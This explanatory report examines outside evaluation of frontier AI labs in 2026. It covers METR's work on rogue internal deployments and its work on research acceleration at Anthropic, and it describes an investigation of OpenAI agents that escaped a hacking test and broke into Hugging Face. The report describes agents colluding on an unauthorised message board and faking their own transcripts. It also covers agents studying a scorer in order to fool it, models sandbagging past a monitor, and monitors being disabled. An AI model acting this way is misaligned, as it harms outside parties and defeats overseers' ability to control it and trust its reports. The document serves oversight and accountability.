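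UK AISI published these findings on 1 December. By then, OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra for almost three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 and the public version has stricter safeguards. The institute may have warned OpenAI privately before the release, but customers and other governments had to wait for the published findings.

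Long tasks also take up much of a short testing period. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, more than half of the three days Apollo had with the same model. An evaluator can do several runs at once, but if a fault in the set-up spoils them, there may be no time to start again.

Short tests tend to understate what a model can do. When the security company Irregular tested Astra before release, the model solved 86 of 226 hard hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The most alarming evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own experts, not its outside testers. OpenAI's experts gave the model more time and up to 64 subagents, and it broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the attack to the official version.

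The company was also using Astra internally before the launch. It required the model to pass alignment tests before this internal use began, but the tests were the company's own. Outsiders who test a nearly finished model arrive too late to inform the decision to use it internally, which is one argument for embedding evaluators in companies permanently.

### Why the tests are still worth having

UK AISI's experts needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak in an earlier generation of models, but several hours in a later one. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The department was praising its own institute, and it admits that every system tested could still be bypassed. Even so, a developer that learns of a vulnerability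 before release can fix it before criminals find it, and companies do seem to use what they learn.

Outside testers can also compare unreleased models from different developers, which the developers can't do themselves. UK AISI, for example, can run the same attack simulation on unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An institute that tests each generation of models can also show how quickly a danger is growing, even if each result shows only the minimum a model can do.

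None of this gives testers power over a release, and only a law could reliably do that. But people other than the developer can act on the findings. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline, both of which they could do without OpenAI's permission.

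## METR's assessments of whole companies

In 2026 METR began assessing whole companies to study questions that can't be settled by testing one finished model. These include how much the model has sped up its developer's research and what thousands of copies of it could do unnoticed on the company's servers. METR first examined four developers together, then spent eleven weeks measuring the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

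### Could agents inside a company go rogue?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied private information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out in May.

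METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might start extra copies of itself on the company's servers and label them as ordinary jobs. METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful things agents are able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards).

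An AI agent can have a motive without any ill will. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a discussion from a careers organisation, considers why an agent would grab more computing power. An agent with a hard task and too few resources would have a reason to do so.

Some of the evidence on opportunity came from a separate exercise, described in METR's June progress report (METR, 2026). A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do most of their planning in writing.

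That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in writing. OpenAI's monitor missed most cases in which GPT-6 Astra sandbagged as instructed, which suggests the safeguard METR relied on in the spring could weaken quickly.

METR judged overall that internal agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It judged that the agents could not make these deployments highly robust, so a company that looked hard for one could probably have shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

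"Plausibly" makes this a weak claim, and nobody reported finding a rogue deployment. But testing a single model could not have supported even this claim, because the opportunity for a rogue deployment depends as much on the company's permissions and monitoring as on the model. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

### What METR accepted in return for access

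The pilot agreements gave companies no right to approve the public report. This made METR more independent than it had been under some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But METR openly acknowledged what it had conceded elsewhere.

Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its private information. The four named participants stayed, but a fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing.

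Companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals.

METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed important. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but if METR kept weak flattering ones, the report would be slightly too favourable to the companies. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a reader can't tell which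 of the four had the worst monitoring.

METR stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Nothing it has admitted suggests that the main finding is false.

### Eleven weeks inside one company

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied a single company, Anthropic. It wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's work on AI, because a large speed-up could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone was prepared for them. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

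Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a different project, with a six-person METR team.

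METR asked for a great deal of data and received most of it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the list. It includes:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and on the computing power it used
- headcount, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances
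- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys, forecasts for a future model, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share, and the interviews avoided some particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the best informed at the company on this question, met the team often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work.

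METR therefore depended on Anthropic's staff for much of its raw material. This is hard to avoid, since only insiders know where the records are and what they mean. A company would also struggle to falsify so many kinds of data consistently. But this dependence means METR's assessment falls short of the highest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, where the auditor could rule out deception by the company.

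### What "1.9 times" means

To say that progress has sped up, METR needed a way to measure it. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. No benchmark stays useful for long, because models eventually solve nearly all of it, and an old model and a new one have often taken different tests. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores under a formula like this:

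expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here the parameter a controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. So a model that scores 50% on a hard benchmark ranks above one that scores 50% on an easy benchmark, even if neither has taken the other's test. Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI, and METR could see its scores for Anthropic's unreleased models.

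METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate it rises by 19, so Anthropic gains in 12 months what used to take almost 23. By October 2026, its best internal models would be roughly where the old trend would have put them in September 2027. The two ends of the confidence interval give April 2027 and August 2028 instead.

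Faster progress leaves people less time to prepare for a dangerous capability. If the old trend put that capability two years away, they now have less than 13 months. METR's project faced the same problem, since during its eleven weeks of work Anthropic would have made as much progress as it would in about 21 weeks at the old rate.

This is not yet a runaway process, which would require the rate of progress to keep rising as each model made work on the next one faster. If the index kept rising by 19 points every year, Anthropic would gain an extra 0.9 years on the old trend each year, but its progress would not speed up again.

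### Evidence from unreleased models

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew three of them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, during METR's assessment.

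thezvi thinks the internal models rule out the argument that there was one big jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but considers that argument reasonable on the public data alone. Outsiders would have to wait for the internal models to be released, and by then the company would probably be using better ones.

Other kinds of public figures are hard to interpret. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration would occur even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing at their earlier rates of about 10-fold and 3- to 4-fold a year, because Anthropic would become a larger share of the total.

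### How far the estimate could move

METR also repeated the analysis with different choices about, for example, which models to include and when the faster period began. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across these alternatives.

When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is below the 95% interval. The interval accounts for noise in the scores under one method of analysis, but not for the possibility that another method is better. At 1.4, a year of work would be worth about 17 months at the old rate, which is a noticeable speed-up but a much smaller one.

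METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its speed-up look larger than it was and favour the lower figure. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and favour the higher figure. The published evidence does not show which is right.

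The units of such an index are also artificial. Nobody knows whether a ten-point gain among today's best models is as much progress as a ten-point gain among the models of 2024. The more the scale stretches its upper end, the more acceleration the same test results would show.

METR says it might be overestimating the speed-up, because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could instead be underestimating the speed-up if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index has missed growth in what the models can do in the real world.

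Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project hold this view.

The range of 1.3 to 3 is people's judgement based on several kinds of evidence, including some they can't publish, so it can't be reproduced with a formula. An increase of 1.3 times might be just an ordinary good year. If the figure were 3, Anthropic would be making as much progress in one year as it previously made in three, and a review that took six months would be out of date by about eighteen months of progress at the old pace when it appeared.

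### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up because it hires more researchers, buys more chips or makes a lucky discovery. Anthropic may well have used more training compute than before, but METR is confident that the growth in compute didn't accelerate in a way that could explain the company's speedup.

METR found the acceleration surprising because progress in AI has depended heavily on using more computing power, and other improvements tend to become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. To double the pace without speeding up the growth in computing power, a company would have to greatly increase some other input, and research work done by AI is an obvious candidate.

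METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The 80% applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old rate is 1 and the current rate is 2, the extra is 1 and AI's share of it is 0.8. Without AI's contribution, the company would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying its speed by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

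The effect would probably be somewhat larger than 1.7 compared with a company that had no AI help, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the period METR compares against. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic likewise classed none of its August work as fully autonomous. A large speed-up therefore doesn't require full autonomy. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

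### Why a factor of twelve is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than these figures indicate. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's speed.

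The second reason matters even if every answer is accurate. Suppose that AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, perhaps because it consists of waiting for experiments to run. Work that used to take one day now takes

0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 days,

so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. If AI speeds up 80% of the work, the overall gain is still less than fourfold. Someone who judges by the hours spent at the keyboard could honestly report a factor of 12 in both cases.

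Faster researchers also compete for the same chips. If each person can design five experiments in the time one used to take, but the company can run only twice as many as before, most of the new experiments will wait. Some will also be less valuable, because people try the most promising ideas first and, when experiments take less work to design, also try ideas they would otherwise have skipped.

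Anthropic's more careful surveys gave lower numbers. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) published its own survey of AI users in May. The median self-reported gain in speed was threefold, while the median gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

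Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked instead from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported. Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line was as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The assumption about quality is a large one. Kwa also noted that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the maths but no second person had. Doubling each researcher's output could also less than double the company's progress, since research needs computing power as well as researchers.

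Experiments, the alternative to self-reports, have become harder to run. METR had measured AI's effect by having software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported that by February 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the experiment would tend to underestimate AI's effect, whereas self-reports tend to overestimate it.

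The polls may still contain some information about the trend. If staff exaggerate by the same amount each time, which nobody has checked, a doubling in a few months would show that the newer model helps them much more.

### Whether the pace could rise again

METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress at Anthropic, such as a shortage of data, algorithmic ideas, or computing power for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one within the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't judge what changed METR's mind.

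thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes a more cautious one by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. These forecasts assume that the speed-up will itself keep speeding up. METR's published result is one comparison between two periods, and it is compatible with a single step up to a new, steady rate. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, which is a good reason to prepare for it, but a much weaker claim than a date.

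METR's result is harder to reconcile with forecasts of little change. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The team's surprise makes the result less likely to reflect what they hoped to find.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also writes its own assessments of the danger from its models, which METR has reviewed since 2025. The first review covered Anthropic's assessment that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR judge whether the public version was misleading (METR, 2025). Anthropic later shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version on 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed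 both and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a narrower scope. The risk report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests of research skill and monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

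The next risk report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that the models now did too well on the best task-based tests for the results to distinguish safe from dangerous levels of skill. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on judgements about how much faster its research was going.

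### The early-warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. METR calls it an early-warning threshold because a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe remains low.

Under the October 2024 version of the policy, a model would cross the threshold if it could cause, in one year, what would have been two years of progress at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress in "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold increase in a single year.

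According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the August 2026 report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Whether Anthropic had become "twice as fast" can depend on the comparison, even if everyone agrees on the data. METR compared the company's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The August report compared it with a hypothetical Anthropic that had no AI, and the 2024 definition used an even earlier period. On METR's central figures, the total speed-up in October was a factor of about two, but AI's part of it was a factor of about 1.7 or somewhat more.

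### The public and private versions

METR read a private version of the August report, which differed from the public version on the size of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

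Anthropic's public statement that the acceleration was "less than two" was its best guess, and may have been true. But a reader would have taken it to mean clearly below two, whereas Anthropic privately thought the figure might be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

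METR assessed the risks in a second document published on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a personal comment that thezvi quotes. After reading the acceleration report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. The statements are compatible because METR was judging the July models, while Cotra was writing in November.

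Declaring the threshold crossed would not necessarily have required Anthropic to stop anything, since in February it had withdrawn its pledge to pause. But an early warning is meant to give other people time to react. METR's correction came 83 days after Anthropic's statement, and in that time Anthropic finished training at least one more model.

Without access to the private version, METR could have criticised the reasoning in the public report, as it did in May, but could not have known that the company's own estimate was so close to the threshold. Comparing the two versions may be the most useful thing that outside reviewers did in any of METR's work with Anthropic. METR needed permission to read both documents and report that they differed, but it did not need to run any new tests.

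### Most of the key evidence is missing

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any private information before publication. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of the data METR had seen. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its rivals.

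METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. It used this right fully, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This arrangement was stricter than the spring pilot's, under which METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. METR still found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

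METR thinks the public has to trust its judgement much more than is ideal for a question this important. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert could have reached a different answer from the same data. Because nobody else can examine that data, the published argument rests mainly on the benchmark index, which is easier to show to the public but was not the evidence that most convinced METR.

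Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them with complete independence. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

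His argument is strong for the kind of secret that Apollo Research considers hardest to protect, a method that can be explained in a few sentences. Someone who wants AI progress to slow down should not want Anthropic to publish such a method.

The case for redaction is less convincing for estimates of how large the speed-up is. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates, but a more precise number reveals much less about the method behind the speed-up than a description of that method would. Rivals could still learn from the number that a line of research is worth funding, but it would also help governments and the public judge how much time they have. Anthropic alone decided which of these considerations mattered more.

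Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome, because it was preparing to list its shares when METR's report appeared. News that its models were improving twice as fast might attract investors, while the methods behind the improvement would be worth more if kept secret. There is no evidence that this influenced the redactions, and METR's conclusions were alarming enough that a company concerned only with its share price might have preferred not to commission the work. But an investor and a safety researcher would have hidden many of the same facts, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions whether the motive was profit or safety.

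A government body could read the full report without publishing it, in line with Charnock and colleagues' proposal. thezvi suggests Congress should see everything, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second team of evaluators, with the same access but no part in the first analysis, could also check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. This would reveal little more to competitors than the first analysis had.

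McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its redactions. He promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That could make some of the missing evidence public, though Anthropic would again choose which parts.

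## The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Two weeks before METR began its planned assessment of Anthropic, it went into OpenAI at very short notice to investigate a break-in. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

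OpenAI didn't know who was behind the attack either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led its staff to look into a cyber test, and on 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were probably behind the attack. The company announced this on 21 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates.

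### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved, and the work started that evening. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. No public authority appointed them, and they had access only because OpenAI allowed it. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

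OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the break-in. The test had contributed, because about 30–40% of its targets were probably impossible to break into by the required method, which pushed agents towards cheating. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's response.

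The on-site investigation was planned to last two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They asked for more and received about 200, but they didn't get the full contents of a message board the agents had used until late on the last day. They told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and the company invited them back for two days in early August.

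On that visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and found the sender of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' relevant activity. It then invited the team back for another two days and supplied a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts.

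The extra days changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have held them to the original two days, and they would have had no way to insist on more.

The investigators interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of chain of thought, and OpenAI let them publish 30 of these word for word. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.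 An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need around 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

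These agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Mother Jones quoted Greenblatt as writing that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", and called the result "not exactly a complete study".

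The investigation also had an unusual conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was reading the agents' transcripts, was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

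The number of messages is a more reliable finding than the claims about why the agents acted. The count depends on fairly simple text searches, which people can check, whereas the claims depend on Sol's interpretation of the agents' reasoning. Another company's model could have repeated a sample of the analysis, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its raw transcripts.

### Two reports on one day

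The investigators and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

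OpenAI's report covers a longer period and describes warnings that the outsiders had no remit to examine. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity that staff traced to the cyber test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They shut it down and made some repairs. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the agents started a new message board the next day.

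Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. That may be true, but nobody independent has checked it. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, so they couldn't say whether the cause was bad judgement by a few people on call or a company in too much of a hurry.

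The investigation's cut-off date also excluded an incident six days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says this model is from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. OpenAI began releasing Astra eight days after the reports came out.

The accounts also emphasise different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for such material. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They linked 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time to an interest in the scorer, and 89 to an interest in solutions or other agents' records.

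These motives overlap, and the team did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The difference still matters in practice, because a company can deal with an agent that looks for answers by hiding them better, but an agent that studies how its work will be checked threatens the checks themselves. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agent's actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but successful tampering on a larger scale might have left no evidence.

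Neither report's evidence is certain to be intact. By 19 July agents had administrator access to a system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. They also don't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

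How training produced this behaviour is a harder question. OpenAI says it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which is a plausible explanation. The outsiders couldn't test that explanation or see whether the model would do the same thing again, because OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting it after the incident.

### What public authorities can demand

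Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI in early August. They told the company to preserve its records, protect staff who reported wrongdoing and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They could not enforce the last demand by letter, but they also warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep evidence, a threat METR could not have made.

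Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. METR's team had no right to any of the information it demands. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to name every employee involved in the incident or the testing that led to it, and everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. OpenAI must hand over drafts as well as final documents. For any document it has destroyed, it must say who destroyed it, when and why.

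The order lets OpenAI withhold legally privileged material but makes no general exception for trade secrets. The privilege exception could be important because OpenAI says its outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were there to assist its lawyers, so it may argue that some of their work is privileged. The demand for names also has a drawback, since employees who complained in confidence may not want a state government to know who they are.

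Federal authorities have similar powers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Answering a senator's questions is voluntary, but a Senate committee can subpoena documents and require witnesses to testify under oath. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue civil investigative demands and ask a court to enforce them. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Investigators looking at several companies can compare OpenAI's safeguards with its rivals', which a team confined to one company's office cannot do.

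California alleges that OpenAI's agents had also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. One case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and led to a hearing in Australia. A hearing can make a company answer to the people whose government it affected. But Australian authorities have far less power over engineers and records in California than over those in Australia, so they depend heavily on OpenAI's cooperation or on American help.

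### California's lawsuit

California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company's business arm. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people.

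OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger number is the company's own count of losses of control, not of successful attacks, and some of the incidents may have harmed nobody. If the state's account is right, the difference of more than 50 is the clearest sign of what legal pressure can add to voluntary disclosure.

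California also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent in a training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but still had no automatic way to stop that run.

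The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any gains from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change its conduct would probably still matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

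OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California was targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, but the state accuses it of stonewalling. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

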